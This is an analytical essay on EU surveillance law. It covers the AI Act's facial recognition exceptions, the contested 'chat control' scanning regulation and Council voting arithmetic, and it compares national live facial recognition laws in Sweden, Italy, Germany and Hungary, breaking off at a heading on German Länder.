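After negotiators reach a political deal on the main points of an EU law, officials write the legal text. In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, accused the Council of changing the AI Act deal at that stage. She said that a text of 22 December let police run facial recognition on recorded images without a court's approval, and that negotiators had not agreed to this earlier in the month. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'* gives her account, based on reporting by Politico.

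Parliament's announcement of the deal partly supports her. In it, Parliament said police would use post RBI only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The final Article 26(10) has looser rules on which offences qualify and who can give permission, and it exempts the first identification of a potential suspect, the most common reason to search a police photo database.

Hahn's charge is too strong a description of the final law, which requires permission for targeted searches. But Verfassungsblog points out that police can obtain it up to 48 hours late without showing that the case was urgent. It is unclear from the public record whether officials altered an agreed point or filled in one that tired negotiators had left vague. Members of Parliament had almost three months to object before they approved the Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46.

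Spain held the Council presidency when officials wrote the December text. In its 2021 comments on live searches, Spain had argued that a permit from an administrative body was not comparable to one from a judge. A presidency has to find a majority among 27 governments, so the text is weak evidence that Spain had changed its mind.

### Compulsory scanning of private messages

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse, which opponents call "chat control". It would have required companies to search their users' messages and files under a detection order. The procedure had four main steps:

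1. A messaging or storage service assesses the risk that people use it to abuse children, and takes measures to reduce that risk.
2. If a significant risk remains, a national authority asks a court or an independent administrative authority for a detection order.
3. The order obliges the service to search for abuse material for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one. Grooming means that an adult approaches a child online in order to abuse the child sexually.
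4. The service reports what it finds to a new EU centre, which removes obviously mistaken reports and passes the rest to the police.

A judge might have to approve the order, but it would be addressed to a service, or part of one, and would cover everyone who used it, whether or not they were suspects.

To find known images, the search would use software that turns each picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images investigators have already confirmed as illegal. New images have no fingerprint on file, so a classifier, an AI model trained on examples, has to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. Another classifier looks for grooming in written conversations and has to tell an abuser from an aunt or a teenage boyfriend.

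Many services protect messages with end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read them. A company running such a service could comply with an order to scan messages only by client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks the content before encrypting it. A group of security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

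### Why small error rates matter

As with a watchlist at a railway station, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how rare the target is. Suppose people send 100 million images a day over a service, and 1,000 of them are new abuse images. A classifier finds nine in ten of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 lawful images. The second column applies the same classifier to 1,000 suspects who were named by a judge and send 20 images each. All the figures are invented.

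| | Everyone on the service | 1,000 suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Images scanned in a day | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Abuse images among them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Abuse images found | 900 | 450 |
| Lawful images wrongly flagged | about 100,000 | about 20 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 0.9% | about 96% |

At 30 seconds per alert, checking the first column would take moderators about 840 working hours a day. They would mostly see strangers' holiday pictures, medical photographs and private nudes. If the service skipped that check, the police would have to do the work and innocent users would come under suspicion.

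Searching everyone also finds twice as many abuse images in this example, including those sent by people no police force suspects. Supporters consider this the main reason for scanning. If the classifier wrongly flagged one image in a million instead of one in 1,000, about 90% of the alerts in the first column would be correct. Fingerprint matching can come much closer to that lower error rate than a classifier can, which is one reason the dispute now centres on new images and grooming.

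An accurate match is not always evidence of a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office reported that about half of the roughly 205,000 tips it received from the American reporting centre in 2024 were not relevant under German criminal law.

### The case for scanning

The Commission argued in 2022 that leaving detection to companies had failed. A single company made up to 95% of the reports of child sexual abuse in 2020, although abusers used many services. The Commission also noted that states had begun to write their own rules, which services operating across borders would find hard to follow. The abuser, the child and the server may all be in different countries.

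Police and child protection bodies have made similar arguments. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations when the legal basis for voluntary scanning was about to lapse in March 2026. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*.

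In a negotiating session in November 2026, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This shows that companies miss a lot, but it is only weak support for scanning private messages, because most TikTok videos are public. Meister (2026), who published leaked negotiating papers, reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council's own lawyers see no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

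### How parliaments bound their ministers

Austria's parliament acted early. In November 2022, a committee of its lower house, the National Council, adopted a binding position against the proposal as it then stood, objecting to general scanning of messages and to weakening encryption. Under Article 23e of the Austrian constitution, a minister may depart from such a position in Council negotiations and votes only for compelling reasons of foreign or integration policy, and must first go back to parliament. The parliament could therefore resist surveillance that a common rule would impose without claiming that the EU had acted at the wrong level.

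In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government not to support EU proposals that would make end-to-end encryption impossible. Such motions are not legally binding, but they are politically awkward to ignore. In October 2024 the government announced that it would abstain on a revised version of the regulation, citing a warning from its intelligence service that scanning on encrypted services would endanger the country's digital security. Because the motion and the warning both gave the government reason not to support the regulation, it is hard to tell how much either contributed to the decision.

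Denmark's European affairs committee gives ministers a mandate before important votes, and a minister may not proceed if a majority opposes the position. Yet Denmark was one of the strongest supporters of scanning and led the push for it as Council presidency in the second half of 2025. A parliament that can bind its minister can still support scanning.

Germany's opposition did not depend on a binding mandate. As the proposal neared a vote in October 2025, the leader of the Christian Democrats in the Bundestag compared scanning without suspicion to opening everyone's letters, and the Social Democratic justice minister also ruled it out. The Danish presidency then dropped the planned vote.

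### The arithmetic of a blocking minority

The Council adopts this kind of law by qualified majority, which requires 15 of the 27 states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. At least four states representing more than 35% of the population can block a law. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because only votes in favour count towards the majority.

The table lists the larger opponents of compulsory scanning in autumn 2025, with their approximate shares of the EU's population.

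| State | Share of population | Main source of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% | Governing parties and ministers |
| Poland | 8.1% | Government |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | Government, after motions in parliament and advice from the intelligence service |
| Czechia | 2.4% | Government |
| Austria | 2.0% | Binding position of parliament |
| Total | about 35.1% | |

Smaller opponents such as Luxembourg added a little more. Without Germany, the other four had less than 17%, so their opposition mattered only if Germany also opposed the regulation. Without Austria, the group would have fallen just short of the threshold unless smaller states made up the difference. The Austrian parliament could not stop the regulation alone, but its position made one of the necessary votes unusually hard to change, because an Austrian minister had to ask parliament before accepting any compromise the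 presidency offered.

Earlier presidencies had faced the same obstacle. Belgium took a vote off the agenda in June 2024 when it could not find a majority. Opponents could also cite the Council's own legal service, which had warned in 2023 that scanning private communications without suspicion would probably breach fundamental rights.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

On 26 November 2025 the Council agreed a position without compulsory scanning, Tsai (2025) reports in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*. Companies could still scan voluntarily, under a temporary permission that the law would make permanent. Critics quoted by Tsai say the text would press companies to scan by judging them on whether they do.

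Parliament's position of November 2023 kept detection orders but allowed them only against suspects, with a judge's approval, for a limited time and as a last resort.

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to scan | A court or independent authority orders the company to | A judge orders the company to | The company |
| Whose messages | Everyone on the service or part of it | Suspected users or groups | Everyone on the service, if the company wishes |
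| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | No duty to scan |

Blocking compulsory scanning did not keep everyone's messages private, because the Council's version still allows surveillance of people who are not suspects. Parliament's version compels surveillance but limits it to suspects, so it contains risk better if the measure is fewer and narrower uses. A Council majority prefers to let companies choose. According to Meister, governments also doubt that compulsory searches of suspects would be practical, because police can already get suspects' data from the companies.

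### The temporary rules of 2026

EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them. A temporary 2021 regulation provided one until 3 April 2026. On 28 January 2026, the member states' ambassadors backed an extension to April 2028. Parliament wanted the exemption to end in August 2027 and to allow searches for new child sexual abuse material or grooming only after a concrete report. The talks collapsed on 16 March, and on 26 March Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026).

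The exemption lapsed a week later, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. The companies blamed the EU for the legal uncertainty. Meister calls this scanning illegal. A common rule against surveillance was thus formally in force for more than three months while some of the largest services ignored it.

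Governments then revived the extension. Parliament amended it on 9 July, and the Council adopted the amended version on 23 July, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). The new rules run until 3 April 2028 and exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The Council noted that accepting this exclusion in the interim rules did not bind it in the talks on the permanent law.

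The temporary rules do not let national parliaments opt out, even if they object to Google scanning their citizens' email. Austria's parliament can therefore affect voluntary scanning at home only if its position prevails in Brussels.

### Where the permanent law stands

By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they failed to agree on private chats at their sixth trilogue on 29 September. Parliament's team insists that searches target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material.

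Governments disagree widely about how much scanning companies should be allowed to do. At least nine want companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* summarises. France and Hungary have pressed for the broadest scope since the spring. In June, Italy, Poland and Austria were still critical of any scanning by companies. Germany favoured broad voluntary scanning, despite its public statements the year before.

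The German government is divided. The interior ministry, run by the Christian Democrats, supports voluntary scanning without suspicion, according to a campaign alliance that has asked the Social Democratic justice minister to stop it (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). If Germany votes for a broad voluntary rule, its former partners would no longer have a blocking minority.

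Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports from the same cable that Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, has considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators by involving the leaders of its political groups. The presidency denied having contacted the group leaders. It has also proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that this could open the way to client-side scanning. That would reopen a point opponents thought they had won in the spring.

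Ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss the Council's mandate. Nearly 600 scientists had urged them the day before to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The next trilogue is due on 8 December. If it fails, voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages stays legal until April 2028.

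### What a vote in the Council adds

| | Reasoned opinion | Binding mandate |
|---|---|---|
| When a parliament can use it | Eight weeks after the proposal | Until the Council's last vote |
| Permitted grounds | Subsidiarity | Any |
| Weight | One or two of 54 votes, with 18 usually needed | The state's full vote in the Council |
| Effect if enough states join in | The Commission reviews the proposal and may keep it | The Council cannot adopt the law |

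Governments, some of them acting for their parliaments, held up compulsory scanning for more than three years and then removed it from the Council's position. No reasoned opinion on a technology law has had a comparable effect. The delay mattered as much as the votes, because objections grew as security researchers, lawyers and intelligence services examined the proposal, long after the eight-week subsidiarity check had ended.

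Binding mandates do not explain the whole result. Austria, which had one, supplied about 2% of the EU population, while Germany supplied more than half of the blocking minority without one. Germany's position was weak because it rested on party leaders' statements, and the same coalition was backing voluntary scanning within a year.

Governments that wanted stricter rules on facial recognition had less reason to build a blocking minority, because the national option let them keep the ban at home. Opponents of surveillance thus fight a common rule hardest when it removes their power to refuse, and may not contest wide exceptions that they do not have to use.

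Negotiating records are better evidence of governments' positions than of their motives. The German cable is one delegation's account of what others said. France described giving up the scanning of encrypted messages as a concession to Parliament, but a negotiator would say that whether or not France still expected to win the point. The Council's note on the September trilogue is even harder to interpret. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a campaigner's summary of the note, reports that some governments opposed targeted orders against specific users, while others opposed orders that lead to indiscriminate scanning. A count of governments against detection orders would put both groups on the same side.

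## National laws on live facial recognition compared

By December 2026, at least three member states (Sweden, Italy and Germany) had used the AI Act's national option to let police scan faces live in public. The German law covers only the federal police, and the state of Hesse has its own police law on the subject. A 2025 Hungarian law lets police identify people at banned assemblies, but it fits none of the Act's exceptions for live searches. Most other member states have not legislated, so the Act's ban still applies there.

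The count of three is a minimum, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish the laws that states must send it. A power to use live facial recognition can also be part of a general police bill, as it was in Germany, and few people outside the country would look for it there.

All three parliaments gave their police more freedom than the AI Act gives by default. The table compares the main rules. The Italian column follows the draft the government sent to parliament in June 2026. The cabinet changed some safeguards in August but kept the structure, according to *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026).

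| | Sweden | Italy (June draft) | Germany (federal police) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing people who may be victims of crime; people about to commit a serious violent crime; suspects and convicts | All three purposes in the AI Act, including any missing person | Urgent danger, for example to life, and certain missing people |
| Offences | Annex II, if the offence can bring four years in prison | Annex II, if the offence can bring four years in prison | Danger is the ground, rather than suspicion of an offence |
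| Who gives permission | A court for investigations, a prosecutor for prevention and for finding convicts | A judge for investigations, a prosecutor for prevention and missing people | A judge, as a rule |
| Urgent cases | Police start first and apply within 24 hours | Police start first and apply within 12 or 24 hours, depending on the purpose | The rule allows exceptions, within the AI Act's 24 hours |
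| Deletion | After a refusal, or if police had no grounds | After a refusal, or if police break the conditions or miss a deadline | After a refusal, under the AI Act |
| Oversight | Privacy authority, which hears of every use | Privacy authority, once the judicial authorities agree to the notice | Federal data protection commissioner |
| Recorded images | Outside this law | New power to store the faces of people attending events | A separate bill on searching public images online |

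### Sweden

Sweden's *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) is stricter than the AI Act on missing people and terrorism. Police may use live facial recognition to find a missing person only if they suspect a crime, whereas the AI Act would also allow a search for a confused pensioner who has wandered away from a care home. They may use it to prevent an attack only if there is an imminent risk that a particular person will commit a serious crime endangering life, while under the AI Act a foreseeable terrorist threat is enough.

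The limit on using live facial recognition against terrorism is less strict than it appears, because the suspect rule also covers attempting, preparing or conspiring to commit an Annex II offence, if that conduct alone can bring four years in prison. Police can therefore often search for a man they suspect of planning a bombing before the danger is imminent.

*Ansiktsigenkänning med AI-system* (Sandström, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Lund University, describes a similar pattern in an earlier version of the law. It compares the justice ministry's 2025 proposal with the AI Act and Swedish data protection law. The proposal met most of the requirements but departed from them in several places, apparently so that police could use the technology more often and for more offences. This suggests that the ministry looked for flexibility at the limits of the common EU rules, and the clause on preparation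 and conspiracy in the final law fits that description. However, this is a bachelor's thesis about a draft, so it doesn't show that the final law breaches the Act.

According to the government's bill, as summarised by Justitieutskottet, a crime is usually serious enough for a preventive search if the particular act would deserve at least six months in prison. This is not directly comparable with the four-year threshold for suspects, which is based on the highest sentence the law allows. The government also explained that police should normally try other methods first, unless those would be hopeless or take an unreasonable amount of work.

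In Sweden, a court decides whether to permit searches that serve an investigation or prosecution, and a prosecutor decides on searches to prevent crime or find convicts. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* mentions only the court, which makes the law sound stricter than it is. The government preferred prosecutors where possible because they can decide quickly, do no intelligence work of their own and already approve some police access to communications data. The Left Party and the Greens wanted a more secure procedure, but the justice committee rejected their motions.

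Swedish prosecutors cannot approve live searches in their own investigations, which reduces a legal risk. In the Estonian case on phone records, the Court of Justice objected to prosecutors approving access in investigations they direct. It remains open whether Swedish prosecutors are independent enough to approve live searches in other investigations.

A Swedish permit lasts at most a month and must name the person sought, the purpose, the area and the period. The court handles the application in writing, without the public advocate who protects privacy interests in hearings on measures such as wiretapping. The government argued that a live search intrudes less than a secret wiretap. That is true for any one passer-by, but a month of scanning at a station affects hundreds of thousands of people, far more than a wiretap does, and no advocate represents them.

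The right to appeal has a similar gap. A prosecutor who loses in court can appeal, partly because the government wants higher courts to develop case law on a new technology. No one can appeal a prosecutor's decision, and the people the cameras will scan are not parties to a court case. Higher courts will therefore mostly hear complaints that a judge was too strict.

Swedish law also protects people once a search has begun. Its duty to inform them goes beyond the AI Act, while its duty to report each use repeats the Act:

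- If police start an urgent search and stop before anybody has ruled on it, they must still report it. A prosecutor or court then decides whether they had grounds, and police must delete the data if they had none.
- Somebody whom police identify or locate during a criminal investigation has a right to know afterwards. An ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2026) requires the notice to give the purpose, period and area, and makes the prosecutor responsible for sending it.
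- Police must report every use to the privacy authority, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten, including those they began without a permit.

The duty to inform people has wide exceptions. It does not cover searches for intelligence purposes, and authorities can postpone notice for reasons of secrecy. After 18 months, they make a final decision on whether to give it. Passers-by whose scans the system discarded are not notified.

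Two more safeguards will start late. Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2026:806) om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning* (2026) lets the government choose when the duty to register a system in the EU database begins. A review of the facial recognition law's effect on privacy should begin around the middle of 2029, about three years after the law came into force. The law has no expiry date, so it stays in force whatever the review finds unless parliament changes it.

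### Italy before the Commission's warning

Italy started from a stricter position than Sweden. In 2021 its privacy authority, the Garante, refused to approve a live facial recognition system for police called SARI Real Time because no law provided for it. Later that year parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places, except for police uses that the Garante approved. It then extended the suspension to the end of 2025.

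The draft of June 2026 replaced this with three separate powers, according to the Chamber of Deputies' print of the text:

- **Live searches to prevent crime or find people.** A police chief or a senior commander applies to the district prosecutor. A permit covers a defined area and up to 15 days, and the prosecutor can renew it for further periods of 15 days. In an emergency, police must first tell the prosecutor, if only by telephone, and then apply within 24 hours. The prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide.
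- **Live searches in criminal investigations.** The prosecutor applies to the judge who supervises the investigation. The same 15-day limit applies.
- **Searches of recorded faces at events.** A police officer decides, without a permit, after somebody has committed a crime.

In both Italy and Sweden, then, judges are responsible for investigations and prosecutors for prevention. Italian prosecutors are independent of the government and belong to the same profession as judges, so Italy can argue that they are a judicial authority in the AI Act's sense. But after the Estonian judgment, Italy itself transferred decisions on access to phone records from prosecutors to judges, which weakens the argument.

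The draft gave judges less control over urgent investigations than its short deadlines suggest. If there was no time to ask a prosecutor, police could start the search and inform the prosecutor within 12 hours. The prosecutor had to ask a judge for approval within 24 hours of the start, and the judge then had 48 hours to rule. A search could therefore run for three days without a ruling, long enough to cover a whole festival. The AI Act sets a deadline for police to apply but none for the judge to decide.

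The Garante could also learn of a search late. Police would notify it after each live use, but only once the judicial authorities agreed, and the notice could be postponed twice, by three months each time. Police could report repeated uses together. However, the draft required tamper-proof logs kept for five years and a ministerial decree setting minimum accuracy and checks for discrimination. These duties would partly fill the gap before the AI Act's requirements for police systems apply in December 2027.

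The power over recorded faces is likely to affect many more people. Cameras at the entrance would turn each visitor's face into a template, which the system would store with the name and seat number from the ticket. Clubs and organisers could buy the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge, removing a cost that might otherwise slow its spread.

If ten football stadiums each admitted 30,000 people on a weekend, their databases would hold 300,000 faces linked to names, even if nobody threw a flare. Each record would be deleted after seven days, but a stadium with a match every week would hold records of its visitors for almost the whole season.

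The draft forbade untargeted searches, as Article 26(10) does. The comparison is targeted because police need a suspect first, but the data collection is untargeted because it starts before any crime. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, singled out these databases and argued that exceptions, ambiguous wording and weak controls could make the EU's guarantees ineffective, after the Digital Omnibus had already weakened them. At parliamentary hearings in July, one witness asked for the article on preventive live searches to be deleted and questioned what storing a database "locally" meant. Another wanted a ban on incorporating police data into commercial AI models.

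The ministers who drafted the text showed little interest in going beyond the EU's protection. Two articles state that the rules on police AI add no duties to those in the AI Act.

### What changed after the warning

After the Commission's public warning in late July, the governing parties Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia argued about the draft for a week, according to Vinciguerra. In the Chamber of Deputies, the EU policies committee proposed that police send requests for live searches to a magistrate. Opposition members walked out of the committee vote on the draft, though Parliament could only give an opinion on it.

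The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August. Newspapers presented several safeguards as new, but some were already in the June text.

| Safeguard | June draft | Reported result in August | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by both prosecutor and judge | Yes, for live searches in investigations | Yes | Mostly not |
| Permission for preventive live searches | Prosecutor | Prosecutor, despite the committee's proposal | No |
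| Deletion of event data after seven days | Yes | Yes | No |
| No permanent biometric archive | Followed from the seven-day limit | Government stresses it | Mostly not |
| Use of facial recognition after a crime | Only against people whom footage and other evidence already implicate | Narrower conditions | Yes |
| Role of the Garante | Advice beforehand, notice afterwards | Stronger | Yes |

il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists the double check, the ban on permanent archives and the seven-day limit as the new guarantees. All three have a basis in the June draft. Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale in tempo reale salta l'autorizzazione del magistrato* (2026), a short item on a news aggregator, reports that requests for live searches still go to the prosecutor, contrary to the committee's proposal. The two accounts are compatible if the double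 check applies to investigations, as it did in June.

The main real changes were therefore a narrower power to search event data and a stronger Garante. Il Post likewise describes the changes as mainly about collecting biometric data in public places. NT+ Diritto describes the published decree as covering places and events with "particolari esigenze" (particular needs), while the draft referred only to public order needs. If the decree uses that phrase, police have to explain why a match or concert is out of the ordinary, which they could easily do for a derby but perhaps not for a chamber music festival.

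The Commission's warning probably contributed to these changes, although the coalition dispute makes its influence hard to measure. The warning did not remove any of the three powers. The decree still allows databases of ticket buyers, and this part of it affects the most people who are not suspected of anything. Article 5 gave the Commission little ground to challenge the databases, because it bans live identification and they are used for later searches.

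The decree, number 160 of 2026, appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and came into force on 30 September. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights was watching. "Switches on" is premature as a description of police practice because, under the draft, the interior minister still had to set technical rules for live searches. The minister also had three months from the decree's start, until 30 December, to issue rules for the event databases.

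### Germany

A German coalition has allowed the federal police, who guard railway stations, airports and borders, to use live biometric recognition in special danger situations, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). Five years earlier, a different coalition had promised to seek an EU-wide ban on biometric recognition in public places.

The Bundestag's interior committee added live facial recognition to the government's original bill, along with software that analyses video for weapons, conspicuous movements and other possible dangers. Police may identify faces live in cases such as urgent danger to life and the search for certain missing people, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026), a page on a site that tracks how members of parliament vote. In principle, police need a judge's order.

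Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* describes the ground more broadly, as urgent danger to the state or an individual. The AI Act's exceptions do not cover a danger to the state, such as espionage, that involves neither terrorism nor a threat to anybody's life. In such a case, a German court would have to apply the Act over the national law, unless the search served national security and so fell outside the Act.

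The law needed 316 votes in the 630-member Bundestag. On 10 July members approved it by standing up, but nobody established that enough of them were present. The investigative newsroom Correctiv said video showed that they were not. The Bundestag repeated the final vote on 25 September and passed the law by 322 votes to 134, with 118 abstentions. Members voted by name but without a debate, Hausding (2026) reports in *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The Bundesrat also consented, the news agency dpa reported in *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*.

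The Greens and the Left opposed the law. The Greens questioned whether live facial recognition was legal, and the Left warned that surveillance would become normal. The mistake over the majority drew attention that the change itself might not have, because the change was one clause in a rewrite of a 1994 law that also covers drones, phone tapping and deportation custody.

### Hungary

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned assemblies that breach a 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to minors, a ban obviously aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned assembly is a petty offence, punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Parliament also extended police use of facial recognition to all petty offences.

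To identify a marcher, police send a camera image to the state's forensic institute. The institute compares the face with templates from identity documents and returns likely matches. No judge has to approve the search.

If this counted as a live search, it would clearly breach Article 5. Attending a march is not on the Annex II list, does not carry a four-year prison sentence, and does not threaten anyone's life. The law would also fail to meet the requirement for permission from a judge or independent authority. National law could not make the search legal, because states may narrow the list of offences but not extend it.

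Hungary's best defence is that police search stored images, but its strength depends on how quickly the results come back. If the institute returns a name during the march, while officers can still pick the person out, the delay is hardly "significant" in the Act's sense. Civil liberties groups argued in 2025 that the system could work this way. If police send the pictures a week later, the ban on live searches does not apply, even though a marcher who fears a fine has the same reason to stay at home.

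Article 26(10) would give a marcher some protection by requiring later searches to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific criminal offence. But it does not apply until December 2027, and a court would have to decide whether a petty offence counts as one. Until then, the main EU limit is the LED, which allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Identifying a peaceful marcher to collect a €500 fine seems very unlikely to meet that test.

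The Commission said in 2025 that it was examining the law, but had not opened proceedings over the face searches by the end of that year. It was already suing Hungary over the 2021 law on which the ban on assemblies depends, and in June 2025 an Advocate General advised the Court of Justice to find a breach of EU law. A ruling against the 2021 law would weaken the reason for banning the march but would not by itself stop police from using facial recognition for other petty offences.

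Hungary's facial recognition power failed its first large test for practical reasons. The city of Budapest declared Pride a municipal event, and on 28 June 2025 a crowd widely estimated at more than 100,000 marched despite the police ban. Police announced in July that they would not pursue participants. An election in April 2026 gave Hungary a new parliament, which can repeal the law without waiting for the EU to act.

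Madison's argument about larger republics implies that EU rules should protect people best when a national majority turns on a minority. In Hungary, the common rule gave critics a legal argument, but no one enforced it before the march. Italy received its warning while its law was still a draft, although that law follows Article 5 far more closely than Hungary's. Timing partly explains the difference, because a spokesperson can influence a draft in days, while an infringement case against an adopted law takes years.

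### States that kept the ban

The ban on live facial recognition applies by default, so most states that keep it have no law to compare. Some states have set stricter limits in law. Portugal's 2021 law on police video surveillance lets the police use software to analyse footage but not to process biometric data. The government had wanted to include facial recognition but dropped it during the debate in parliament.

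The ban ended an existing use in Czechia, where police had run live facial recognition at Prague airport for years without a specific law. They switched it off in August 2025, six months after Article 5 began to apply. The case is good evidence that the default matters, but the delay also shows that police can keep using a system after a ban takes effect.

France has not allowed live identification. In 2023 the Senate passed a bill for a three-year trial of biometric recognition, but the National Assembly did not take it up. The ban on live searches does not affect police use of facial recognition to search a national database of photographs, which began in 2012.

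For the 2024 Olympics, Article 10 of a French law of May 2023 let the authorities test algorithmic video analysis, in which software looks for events rather than particular people. The government listed eight such events, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people in closed areas, sudden crowd movements and somebody lying on the ground. The law forbade facial recognition, any processing of biometric data and any automatic link to other databases. The system alerts an operator, who decides whether to call anybody.

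An evaluation committee reported in January 2025 that the software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but much worse at detecting abandoned objects and falls. Parliament nevertheless voted to extend the trial, which was due to end in March 2025. In April the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was unrelated to the transport bill that contained it. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

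A system that detects events without identifying people avoids the most serious risk, because an alert about a suitcase does not reveal who is at the station. It also falls outside Article 5, so police do not need a permit or have to meet one of the three purposes. But a city that installs cameras, servers and control rooms for event detection has most of what it needs for facial recognition. The remaining barrier is a sentence in a statute, which a later parliament can delete. The German interior committee put event detection and facial recognition in the same bill.

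### Has the national option spread live recognition?

Critics of the AI Act fear that letting each country decide whether to allow live facial recognition encourages countries to allow it. Between May and September 2026, three parliaments or governments approved its use, including two in countries that had recently opposed or suspended it. Swedish ministers wanted to let police use the technology "i möjligaste mån" (as far as possible) within the Act's framework, according to the Riksdag's justice committee (Justitieutskottet). When the Centre Party asked the Riksdag to reject the bill, the committee first answered that the proposal stayed within that framework, thus using the EU's outer limit to argue that the law was moderate.

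This resembles Oates's prediction that states gather at the central standard, but it is not clear that one state copied another. Sweden had its own reasons to act. In the three years before the vote, gang shootings killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30, and a general election was due in September 2026. Italy had a legal deadline for its decree, and Germany was rewriting a police law that was more than 30 years old. The three laws may have come at about the same time because the Act had just set out what every government could lawfully do.

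The option can also be read as a requirement that governments set out police powers publicly. Before the Act, Czech police could run a live system for years without seeking parliament's approval. Now a government must publish a statute that names the purposes, the offences and the authority that gives permission, and opponents can challenge each of these. In Italy, the Garante, parliamentary witnesses, the Commission and a coalition partner became involved, and the final text was somewhat narrower.

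The national debates had less effect on the laws than this account implies. The Swedish committee rejected all nine demands in the opposition's motions. The German power entered the bill in committee and passed without a final debate. Italy's parliament could only advise. Most of the safeguards in the three laws come more from the Act's common minimum than from national politics, because they repeat conditions the Act already imposes. These include the permit, the 24-hour limit, the deletion after a refusal and the report to the privacy authority.

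Sweden's notice to the people identified, which goes beyond what the Act requires, is the clearest exception. The government wanted the widest powers, but it included the notice because Swedish law already had similar notices for secret surveillance. National legal traditions can therefore add protection even where the opposition loses every vote.

Whether the option to allow live facial recognition has contained risk depends on the alternative. It has clearly allowed more surveillance than the total ban the European Parliament proposed, since police in at least three countries may now do what that ban would have forbidden. The case for the option is stronger when the alternative is no EU law, because a Swedish or Italian government facing the same pressure could then have written a longer list of offences and left out judicial approval, and the Czech system would probably still be running.

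### From the statute book to the street

A permissive law that police rarely use may result in less intrusion than a strict one they use every day. Suppose a Swedish court grants a single one-month permit for a station that 100,000 people cross each day. The system would make about three million face scans. If Italian police obtained ten 15-day permits for small squares with 2,000 passers-by a day, they would make 300,000 scans. In this hypothetical comparison, Sweden has narrower permitted purposes and fewer permits, but ten times as many scans.

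The statutes leave open several decisions that affect the risk. None of the three parliaments has set the score at which the system raises an alert or limited how many people police may search for at once. The Swedish government declined to say how courts should weigh a suspect's crime against the privacy of a crowd, leaving this to be settled in practice. The first few judges to receive applications will therefore decide what "absolutely necessary" means, in written proceedings that may stay secret.

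All three laws also let police act in urgent cases before getting a permit, in some form. Italy's deadlines look strict in one respect and Sweden's in another. This difference matters little if police rarely use the procedure. If most searches begin as emergencies, judges mostly review searches that police have already finished, and the most useful number is the share of searches for which a court later found no grounds.

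Privacy authorities will be the first to see figures on police use of live facial recognition. In Sweden, one authority receives a report of every use and also enforces the AI Act's rules on such use, under an ordinance in Svensk författningssamling (2026). In Italy, notices may reach the privacy authority, the Garante, up to six months late and in batches, so it may learn of several months of searches at once.

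## Differences between regions: police law in the German Länder

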